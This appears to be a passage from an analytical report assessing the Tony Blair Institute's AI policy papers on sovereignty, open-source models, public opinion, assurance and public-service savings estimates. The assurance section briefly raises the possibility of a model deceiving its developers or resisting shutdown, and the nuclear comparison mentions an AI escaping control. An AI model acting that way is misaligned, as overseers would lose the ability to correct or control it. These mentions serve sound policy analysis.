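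This position has support outside the institute, and a think tank without a cloud-computing donor could also hold it. Brookings (2026), the Washington research institute, recommends "managed interdependence", which means mapping what a country depends on and spreading the risk across suppliers and partners. The advice to avoid lock-in to one vendor also doesn't serve Oracle's interests.

Some British researchers want Britain to build more of its own AI capabilities. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) warns that Britain's fragmented approach leaves it strategically dependent, and calls for research, industrial policy and government purchasing to be coordinated to secure domestic capabilities. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that a middle power cannot buy technological sovereignty off the shelf and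 has to build it, but accepts that the frontier models and most of the computing power are in the United States. All sides expect Britain to keep using American technology, but they disagree about how much it should build alongside it.

Since 2023 the institute has changed its view of what sovereignty is for. Blair and Hague saw it mainly as a way for ministers to get independent advice on AI. In 2026 TBI is mostly concerned with whether a country can get and use the best systems. It still lists the talent to evaluate AI among its priorities, and AISI supplies some of that talent. But a government that rents its most important technology needs independent judgement more than one that builds it. TBI's 2026 position therefore makes the 2023 proposal more urgent, even though TBI now gives that proposal less attention.

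### An open-source laboratory in place of a British ChatGPT

The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (March 2026) proposes a national laboratory for open-source AI in place of a national model. In the loose sense most people use, an open-source model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. The paper came out two weeks after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain would become the home of the world's open-source AI talent.

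The case against a British frontier model is mainly about money. In the sovereignty paper, TBI estimated that the chips for one of xAI's supercomputers would probably cost more than the $6 billion the company raised in a 2024 funding round. TBI also expects much of the value to come from adapting models to particular jobs. For example, an astronomer sorting a huge data set needs a small, cheap model trained on that data, and can make one by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

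The laboratory would adapt open models for fields such as health and science, prepare data sets for British start-ups, and build tools that government departments could share. It would also pay to maintain the open-source software that everybody relies on. TBI proposes creating it by expanding the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that already builds such tools. The laboratory would report to the AI minister or to the chief AI officer in Downing Street.

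In support of the plan, TBI says that open-source code is part of 70 to 90 per cent of modern digital systems and was worth £46.5 billion to Britain in 2020. These figures are for ordinary software, and the comparison with AI is limited. Volunteers can write and repair code, but a large model needs a company or a state to spend heavily on training it and then give it away. If those developers stopped releasing their models, the laboratory would be left improving old ones. A related TBI paper on middle powers has a better example. Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in the foreword that his country built its digital state on open-source software and kept it running through a war.

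In its 2024 paper, TBI warned that open release might become a problem as models grew more capable and cheaper to train. It does not repeat this warning in the March 2026 proposal, though AISI has found that open models are close behind closed ones at hacking. The laboratory is more useful because the gap is narrow, but open models are also more dangerous for the same reason. The laboratory would add little to the danger, since it would mostly adapt models that are already public. But a government that had built its services on open models would find it harder to support restrictions on releasing them.

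### The techlash argument

By the summer of 2026 TBI thought the main obstacle to all this was public opinion. Hundreds of people had joined an anti-AI march in London in February, where the same organisers had drawn a few dozen a year earlier. Around Dublin, limits on the electricity grid had held up new data centres, and American legislators had proposed a national moratorium on building them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) answers with an argument that runs roughly like this:

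1. No single country can stop frontier AI, which will go on developing whatever any one government does.
2. Countries that miss a technological revolution fall behind, and the damage compounds.
3. Bans and moratoriums therefore cost a country a great deal and don't deal with what worries people.
4. People distrust AI largely because they doubt that their governments can manage it.
5. Governments should therefore adopt AI with confidence, show quick improvements in public services, and earn trust by having AI systems independently tested.

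The claim that no single country can stop frontier AI is true of Britain but much less obviously true of the United States, where most of the leading companies are. It also doesn't apply to countries acting together, which Blair and Hague had in mind in 2023 when they wrote that Sentinel might help to coordinate a slowdown.

Before TBI began to worry about a techlash, it believed that the harm from adopting AI late compounds. In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, TBI's *As the UK’s AI Safety Summit Approaches, Governments Must Take Steps* (2023) told leaders to move early or be left behind. But the harm compounds only while a late country keeps growing more slowly than the others. If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, a country that stays out for 25 years ends up with an economy more than a fifth smaller than it could have been. One that starts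 three years late and then grows as fast as the others stays about 3 per cent behind.

The harm from a short delay can compound only if early adopters gain something that latecomers can't buy. This is less plausible under TBI's account of sovereignty, in which countries buy access to frontier AI. However, reorganising a hospital or a tax office around AI takes years, and latecomers can't buy a way to skip that work. That is a good reason to start early on public services, but it has little bearing on data centres, and even less on how fast companies should train new models.

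### What the polls measure

The evidence that the public is hostile to AI comes partly from TBI's polling. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 British adults for the institute between 30 May and 4 June 2025. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* reports that 38 per cent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. Margetts and Mökander (2025), in *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, put the share who saw a risk at 39 per cent.

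In the July 2026 paper, TBI says that 45 per cent see AI as a risk to British society and 16 per cent see it as an opportunity. These figures don't show that opinion soured in a year, because the earlier question was about the economy and this one was about society. They may also come from the 2025 survey, in which 56 per cent of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, against 26 per cent of weekly users. About half of that sample had not used AI in the past year and about a quarter used it weekly. If occasional users fell somewhere in between, the total would be near 45 per cent.

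TBI takes the gap between users and non-users as a sign that experience builds trust. Causation could as easily run the other way, since people who distrust a technology tend not to use it, and 38 per cent of respondents gave distrust of AI's answers as the main thing putting them off. Regular users were also more likely to be young, male and well paid. Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who contributed to the polling paper, says instead that enthusiasm for AI goes with trust in the public institutions that manage and regulate it. That supports TBI's advice on testing better than its advice on quick wins.

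### Nuclear power as a warning

TBI's main historical example is nuclear power. It argues that public fear and hasty political decisions after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima helped hold the industry back for decades, leading to higher emissions and less secure energy. AI has not had such an accident, and TBI wants governments to avoid repeating the mistake.

This argument has some merit, because closing a safe reactor and burning coal instead does real harm that voters rarely see. But fear was only one reason nuclear power stalled. American utilities were cancelling reactors because of their cost before Three Mile Island, and France brought most of its reactors into service after the accident. The backlash that TBI regrets also followed the accidents, so an industry that wants to avoid a backlash should focus mostly on preventing the first disaster. That would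 favour strict rules early, while TBI uses the example to argue against blunt ones.

The two technologies also fail differently. A country that gives up nuclear power mostly bears the consequences itself. A reactor accident happens in one place, but an AI system that escaped control or helped somebody make a pathogen might do harm anywhere. In 2023 Blair and Hague drew the opposite lesson from the nuclear industry, taking the international inspection of nuclear material as a model for AI.

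### Assurance, and what it can test

TBI proposes AI assurance as an alternative to blunt restrictions, which means testing and certifying systems and auditing the companies behind them, so that others can judge whether to trust them. It wants accredited assessors, recognised qualifications and a way for people to get redress when a system used in hiring, welfare or policing treats them badly. It hopes companies will then compete to be trustworthy.

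The idea goes back at least to the 2024 paper, which suggested a market in outside assessments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out the government's own plans a year before TBI devoted a paper to the subject.

Assurance works quite well for a hiring tool, because an assessor can run thousands of job applications through it and measure whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Frontier models are much harder to assess, because there is no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its developers or resist being switched off. TBI and its co-authors conceded in 2024 that established standards for safe frontier development did not yet exist. As long as companies can refuse to hand over their frontier models, assessors also see only what the companies choose to show them.

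### The autumn of 2026

TBI published its assurance paper on 21 September 2026, together with a paper on rebuilding government around AI. The timing was awkward. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, describes a difficult fortnight for the industry. The researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had then backed calls to "pace" frontier development, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted developers to go as fast as they safely could.

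Blair wrote that governments could not "protect themselves from AI by ignoring it", and that countries which failed to absorb earlier technologies had suffered "profound and compounding disadvantage". He repeated his line from May that AI is "simply the thing". *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (Harding, 2026) reports that Blair also wants intelligence work to rely on AI.

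Blair was talking about whether governments use AI, which doesn't answer Amodei and Altman's point about how fast companies build more powerful models. A government could adopt today's models as fast as Blair likes while companies took longer to build the next ones, and it would have years of work to do before it ran out of uses for the existing models. Amodei and Altman's statements also weaken the claim that frontier AI development will continue regardless, since they are two of the people who set its pace and both say they would consider slowing down. But saying so doesn't commit them to anything, and each may be willing to slow down only if the others do.

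The Elders, a group of former national leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, had taken a different position from Blair in March. In a declaration with AI researchers and Nobel laureates, The Elders (2026) called on governments to manage AI with an urgency that matches the evidence, and rejected claims that they "cannot or should not" regulate it. The signatories also expected great benefits in health care, education and agriculture. TBI does not say that governments can't regulate AI, but it does say that not every country needs a comprehensive law, and its disagreement with The Elders is over how hard to press AI companies.

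Burnham's call on 30 November for humans to keep control of AI was more specific. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
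- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He hopes to have this agreed as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

Burnham and Blair have similar views on AI adoption. Burnham said AI could transform health care, create good jobs and drive growth. The new cabinet committee he will chair is meant to pursue those opportunities as well as manage the risks. His independent checks resemble what TBI calls assurance. He did not propose a pause or a limit on how capable models may become.

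Burnham and TBI differ on frontier AI. Burnham started with the prospect of AI that improves itself without human direction, and concluded that governments must agree on rules soon. TBI's July paper started with the fact that one country cannot stop frontier development, and moved straight to adoption. Events since then have supported Burnham's emphasis. He told MPs that AI tools appeared to have helped in a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, though the investigation was unfinished. The attack, though not a catastrophe, hit one of the departments whose records TBI wants to link.

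Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could lead on such guardrails through the G20, but only if the United States and China take part. TBI's point that no country can stop frontier AI alone is a reason to seek an agreement that includes both, and Blair and Hague treated it as one in 2023.

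## How would AI change public services, and do the savings estimates hold up?

TBI wants the state to find people who qualify for help and pay them without waiting for an application. It set out this idea in *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024), a joint report published that May with Faculty, the London AI company. The report proposed that by 2030 every citizen should have a digital public assistant, a free app or voice service that works out what its user is entitled to and offers it with the checks already done. It called this "pre-approval". TBI's wider plan is the "reimagined state", a government that redesigns its services around AI, shared data and digital identity.

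### A discount without a form

The Tony Blair Institute's best example is help with energy bills, which it covers in *Energy Bills, the Iran War and the Case for Smarter Support* (2026). When gas prices soared in 2022, British ministers subsidised every household because they could not tell which ones were struggling. Households in the richest tenth got an average of £1,350. Portugal had a cheap tariff for poor households, but few applied for it. In 2016 the Portuguese government linked the records of energy companies, the tax authority and the social security system, and began enrolling people automatically. The number of households on the tariff rose from 150,000 to 725,000.

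A British version could work like this:

1. Ministers decide whom to reach, for example households where nobody has an income above £24,000 a year.
2. The tax authority, HMRC, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) use records they already hold to work out which households qualify.
3. They send the energy supplier a yes or a no, without revealing anyone's income, and the supplier cuts the household's prices.
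4. Officials handle the doubtful cases, such as somebody who has just lost a job or moved house.

Step two is the hard one, because HMRC records individuals' incomes and does not link them to households or energy accounts. TBI wants a national digital identity to make those links, but an identity scheme mainly proves who somebody is. To work out a household's income, the state also needs an up-to-date record of who lives together.

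None of these steps needs much AI. A database and a threshold would be enough for most of the work, as they were in Portugal in 2016. Macon-Cooney and colleagues would use AI in the untidy cases to read scanned documents, ask follow-up questions, estimate the chance of approval and pass the case to a suitable official.

The £24,000 rule comes from researchers at the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards. In *Billing me softly*, Brewer, Clegg and Marshall (2026) tested it on survey data and found that it would reach 75 per cent of households in the poorest four-tenths of the population. Extending help only to people on means-tested benefits would miss most households with below-average incomes. But the rule would produce some odd results. A couple with two children, one wage of £25,000 and no means-tested benefits would get nothing, while three friends earning £23,000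 each would get a discount on the house they share.

Brewer and colleagues compared this rule with a fairer test based on total household income. They found that 490,000 working-age couples with children would lose out under the simpler rule, 71 per cent of them in the poorest fifth. They still prefer the simpler rule, because asking households to add up their incomes would cause errors and delays. They suggest a higher threshold for households with children to soften the effect.

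Automatic payment can also wrongly leave people out, and they may never learn that they qualified. Someone who applies and is refused gets a letter and can appeal, but a family the system misses hears nothing. A right of appeal therefore has to include a right to ask for an assessment.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed five safeguards under the acronym PEARS: predictability, explainability, accountability, reversibility and sensitivity. People would be able to see what was about to happen, get reasons for any decision, complain to a named official, have mistakes undone and opt out of automated decisions. Most of these safeguards protect people the system has already identified. The assistant would also let users see and correct their records, which would help those who check them.

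In April 2026 TBI said a basic version for energy support was technically possible, perhaps by the coming winter. In August Brewer and colleagues were more cautious. They recommended that for that winter people declare their own incomes and HMRC check them afterwards, with automatic enrolment to follow.

TBI estimates that withdrawing support from better-off households would have saved at least £10 billion in 2022. This is plausible. Britain has about 28 million households, so paying nothing to the richest tenth would have saved about £3.8 billion. To save £10 billion, ministers would have had to exclude roughly the richest quarter, or reduce payments gradually across a larger group.

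### From joined-up records to a stronger centre

In 2023, Blair and Hague asked for joined-up health data and a single digital identity. The Faculty report expanded these requests into a programme for the whole of government. Departments would give each other documented ways to use their data and services, and could no longer ask citizens for information the state already held. An "AI Mission Control" in Downing Street would direct the work, starting with the 75 most important services.

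Civil servants would get a set of AI agents with more freedom to act as they proved reliable, which Macon-Cooney and colleagues called "earned autonomy". Each agent would start as a "shadow", then become a "helper" and finally a "co-worker", and officials would set the measures of success for moving to each stage. This is a sensible way to limit AI agents, provided that someone can also move them back a stage. Ministers would get a "National Policy Twin", a computer model for testing policies before adopting them.

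The national data library, which TBI promoted in 2025, covers only part of this. Researchers can look for patterns in a million records without knowing whose they are, but a benefits office needs an accurate, up-to-date record for a named person. A library that works well for research could therefore leave the energy discount as hard to pay as before.

*Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (Large and Wain, January 2026) proposes organising public services in three layers. Digital identity would connect each person to their entitlements. Shared platforms, such as a health service built out from the NHS App, would sit on top of this. The third layer, a "system-intelligence layer", would analyse live data from all the services and give early warning of problems. Ministers would "signal and steer", which means watching the data and stepping in when a service crosses a set threshold. They would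 rely less on commands and inspections after the event.

Large and Wain blame the present model of government for poor productivity. They report that spending on staff and other inputs rose by almost 25 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while output rose by 14 per cent. That implies productivity fell by nearly 9 per cent, yet they also put it only 3 per cent below its pre-pandemic level. The two figures must come from different measures.

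In the paper's press release, the Tony Blair Institute (2026) took pre-approval further and suggested that a birth, a rent rise or a job loss could automatically trigger an assessment, and that predictive software could identify households at risk.

*Leading in the Age of AI*, from September 2026, calls for "a stronger centre driving technological transformation across the state", according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Shaping policy & debate* page. This is in tension with January's promise of more freedom for frontline staff. The two are compatible if the centre sets the data standards and lets hospitals and job centres choose their own tools. If the centre also chooses the tools, staff will have less freedom than they do now.

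### Two estimates, two months apart

TBI published two large estimates of what AI could save, one in the Faculty report and the other in *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, which came out in July 2024, days after Labour took office. Their annual figures look similar, but their five-year totals differ.

| | Faculty report, May 2024 | Workforce paper, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
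| Starting point | Government analysis that AI could do about a third of tasks | GPT-4's ratings of 19,281 work tasks |
| Yearly gain at full use, before costs | £58 billion | £41 billion |
| Costs over five years | £9.2 billion | About £20 billion |
| Net gain over five years | About £190 billion | £15 billion |

The May total is more than 12 times the July one. Part of the gap arises because the May estimate measures the value of extra productivity, while the July estimate measures reductions in the wage bill. But most of it probably comes from the assumed speed of adoption. If the annual gain rose to £58 billion in five equal steps between 2025 and 2029, it would total £174 billion before inflation, close to the £199 billion gross total in the Faculty report. That total therefore seems to be based on nearly full adoption within five years. In July, TBI expected the rollout to take two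 parliamentary terms and noted that an ordinary government IT project takes almost four years.

The well-known figure of £40 billion a year is the £199 billion divided by five. TBI described it as the gain after costs, but subtracting the costs leaves £38 billion. More seriously, the July paper had already shown that little of this would turn into cash in the first five years, yet TBI was still quoting "up to £40 billion a year" in January 2026.

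The July estimate is more careful. TBI calculated that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time. It then left out 2.3 million people in overstretched jobs, including doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers, assuming they would use the saved time to work less unpaid overtime and give better care. That reduced the saving to a sixth of all working time. A sixth of the £240 billion wage bill is £40 billion, close to TBI's figure of £41 billion.

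The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* estimates net savings of £10 billion a year by the end of this Parliament and £34 billion a year by the end of the next, if ministers cut the workforce to match. These figures are net of spending on new data systems, AI tools, specialists, training and redundancy payments. TBI also expects digital identity to bring in about £2 billion a year through less benefit fraud, better tax collection and better-targeted support in a crisis.

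### Asking GPT-4 what GPT-4 can do

The estimate of a fifth came from a language model. TBI took its tasks from O*NET, an American database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations. TBI asked GPT-4 to sort each task by features that affect whether AI can do it. It then gave the model those answers and asked what kind of tool could do the task, how much time this would save and whether it would be worth the cost. Finally, it applied the results to British public-sector jobs.

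Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared this to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She said "no amount of remixing" would turn a model's output into sound evidence, according to PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024).

TBI replied that it had written a set of rules for the model and improved them on about 200 tasks by comparing the model's answers with expert assessments and published experiments. The full paper reports one such comparison, in which TBI's estimated time savings of 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project managers were very close to the results of an experiment on similar work. TBI also defended the approach as a form of the "wisdom of the crowd", since a model learns from what many people have written. Blair said that such predictions have "no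 definitive precision".

This is a better defence than the mockery suggested, but it has two weaknesses. First, TBI used the 200 tasks to improve its rules, so good results on those tasks don't show that the rules work on the other 19,000. Second, management analysts and project managers do the kind of desk work that researchers have studied most, so we can infer little from the match about a school caretaker or a prison officer.

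Card's criticism in *Credible Estimates and Open Science* is more useful than Bender's. Card points out that TBI used no human ratings in its final estimates and gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. But Card doubts that experts would have done much better. A task such as compiling data for an environmental report means little outside its job, and people already use software for it. A new tool tends to change such a task rather than simply remove it.

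Wang, Kiran and colleagues used the same method in *ChatGPT on ChatGPT*, a peer-reviewed exploratory study in which GPT-4 rated 1,022 tasks in 51 American public-sector occupations. It seems right to treat TBI's figure as exploratory too. It is a reasonable first guess at how much time AI might save, but too weak a basis for a government budget.

### When saved time becomes money

Suppose an office has 100 staff who decide 10,000 claims a year. TBI's figures imply that a full-time worker costs £48,000 on average, so the office costs £4.8 million. An AI system then saves each worker a fifth of their time.

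If nothing else changes, the office still costs £4.8 million and now has to pay for the AI as well. If managers cut 20 posts, they save £960,000 a year, less the cost of the system and the redundancy payments. If they keep everybody and more claims are waiting, the office can decide 12,500 claims. The cost of each claim then falls from £480 to £384, but the budget stays the same, so citizens get a better service without any direct saving for the Treasury.

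TBI openly offers ministers a choice between spending the savings on more frontline staff and cutting about a million posts. *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024) puts the job losses at 1.15 million. But ministers can't count the same savings towards both lower borrowing and a larger NHS.

The cuts would also be deeper than a sixth among the workers TBI doesn't protect. It protects 2.3 million of the nearly 6 million public-sector workers, so a million lost posts would have to come from the other 3.7 million, or more than one in four of them. The share would be higher still for office staff, because GPT-4's estimates show little time to save for ambulance crews and probation officers.

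Only a small part of this can come from handling claims and applications. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), an Alan Turing Institute study, counts about a billion transactions a year between citizens and central government. About 143 million of them are complex but repetitive, and the study rates 84 per cent of those as good candidates for automation. If AI saved half an hour on each of these, it would free about 37,500 full-time posts. Most of the million would have to come from councils, the NHS, schools and office work that citizens never see.

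AI can save staff time without saving money, as the example of teachers shows. Macon-Cooney and colleagues suggest that AI could save a teacher in England about 12 hours a week on marking and lesson planning, roughly the unpaid overtime that teachers now work. This would improve teachers' lives and might keep more of them in the job, but it would save no wages because those hours are unpaid.

### What trials have measured

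In late 2024, the government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for a three-month trial. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of their working time. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the results in June 2025 at an event with Blair, where he called AI "a present reality", Microsoft reported. But people are poor judges of how much time they save. A smaller evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found that Copilot sped up some writing tasks, but found no evidence that this had made the department more productive.

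Six per cent is less than a third of TBI's estimate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because TBI assumed the fullest possible use of many kinds of AI, including purpose-built systems and robots, while Copilot is a general office assistant. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial and the GPT-4 ratings. TBI projects that better AI will save another 1 per cent of workers' time each year.

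Take-up matters as much as the technology. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, reports a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30 per cent used AI at work. More than half of those users at least sometimes relied on tools their department had not supplied. If three in ten civil servants each saved 26 minutes a day, the civil service would save less than 2 per cent of its time. Hill compares AI to the electric motor, which did little for factories until managers rearranged the machines around it. The comparison supports TBI's view that adding a chatbot to an old process achieves little, but it also suggests that the large savings will come late, since the change in factories took about 40 years.

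The Faculty report gives a more solid figure for older automation. The DWP set up a team in 2017 to automate routine work, and Macon-Cooney and colleagues note that its projects have saved more than 2 million working hours and £54 million. That is good value, but it comes to less than £8 million a year over about seven years. Although AI can do far more than those tools, annual savings across the public sector would have to be several thousand times larger to reach £40 billion.

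Disability benefits give a rough test of the promise to clear backlogs. The same report calculated that better sorting of cases could clear the queue of new claims for Personal Independence Payment within ten months for less than £100,000. In May 2024, 780,000 people were waiting for a decision of some kind, 290,000 of them on new claims. By January 2026, Large and Wain counted about 827,000 people waiting. The DWP may never have tried the method at scale, so the backlog doesn't prove that it fails. But the low estimated cost suggests that something other than money stood in the way.

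The government's own plans are more modest. At the 2025 Spending Review, ministers aimed for almost £14 billion of efficiency gains from all sources in public services by 2028–29, according to the IFS, a public finance research institute. TBI's £10 billion from AI alone would equal about 70 per cent of that. About £9 billion of the official target is meant to come from the NHS, where TBI does not expect AI to reduce the number of doctors and nurses.

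### Old computers, privacy and who is responsible

Many government computers are too old to share data easily. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises public spending, reported that 28 per cent of central government's systems were outdated. Civil Service World's *Industry 5.0* cites a 2023 review which found that eleven digital strategies in 25 years had little lasting success, because they improved websites but not the systems behind them. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) proposes connecting the old systems first and replacing them gradually. This is quicker, but it carries old errors into new services, and an automatic payment can be only as accurate as the records behind it. TBI's *Reimagined State* page acknowledges that without well-managed data, AI may expose the state's failings rather than fix them.

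On privacy, TBI proposes that each department keep its own records and answer only the question it is asked. With the yes-or-no check for energy bills, for example, the supplier learns almost nothing. But TBI also wants software that predicts which families will get into trouble, and this design can't support it, because the software has to combine many facts about every family, including those that never asked for help. Ministers could adopt the yes-or-no checks without the prediction software, and would find the checks much easier to defend.

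Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted a named official to be accountable for every decision, automated or not. This works only if the official has the time and authority to overrule the computer. They also wanted the National Audit Office, which checks whether public money is well spent, to accept that some AI projects will fail. That is reasonable for experiments, but auditors should judge live benefit systems more strictly because people go without money when those systems fail.

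Faculty, which helped write the report, sells AI systems to government and could gain from its proposals. The report estimated that the state would need thousands of AI tools, most of them built with help from private companies. To keep suppliers competing and make it easier to switch between them, TBI would let departments choose their own cloud company and require suppliers of systems such as patient records to let other software connect to them. The state would train its own model only where security required it, at a cost of about £70 million over five years.

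TBI has less of an answer on devolution. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health and education services, but TBI's savings cover public-sector workers across the whole United Kingdom. Ministers in London cannot cut posts in a Scottish school or order a Welsh hospital to join an English health platform. TBI's closest answer is that its platforms are meant to connect separately run services, each choosing its own tools. Some of its best evidence comes from a devolved service. Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, cut delayed hospital discharges by 35 per cent after introducing AI tools to manage its beds, without a stronger centre of government in London.
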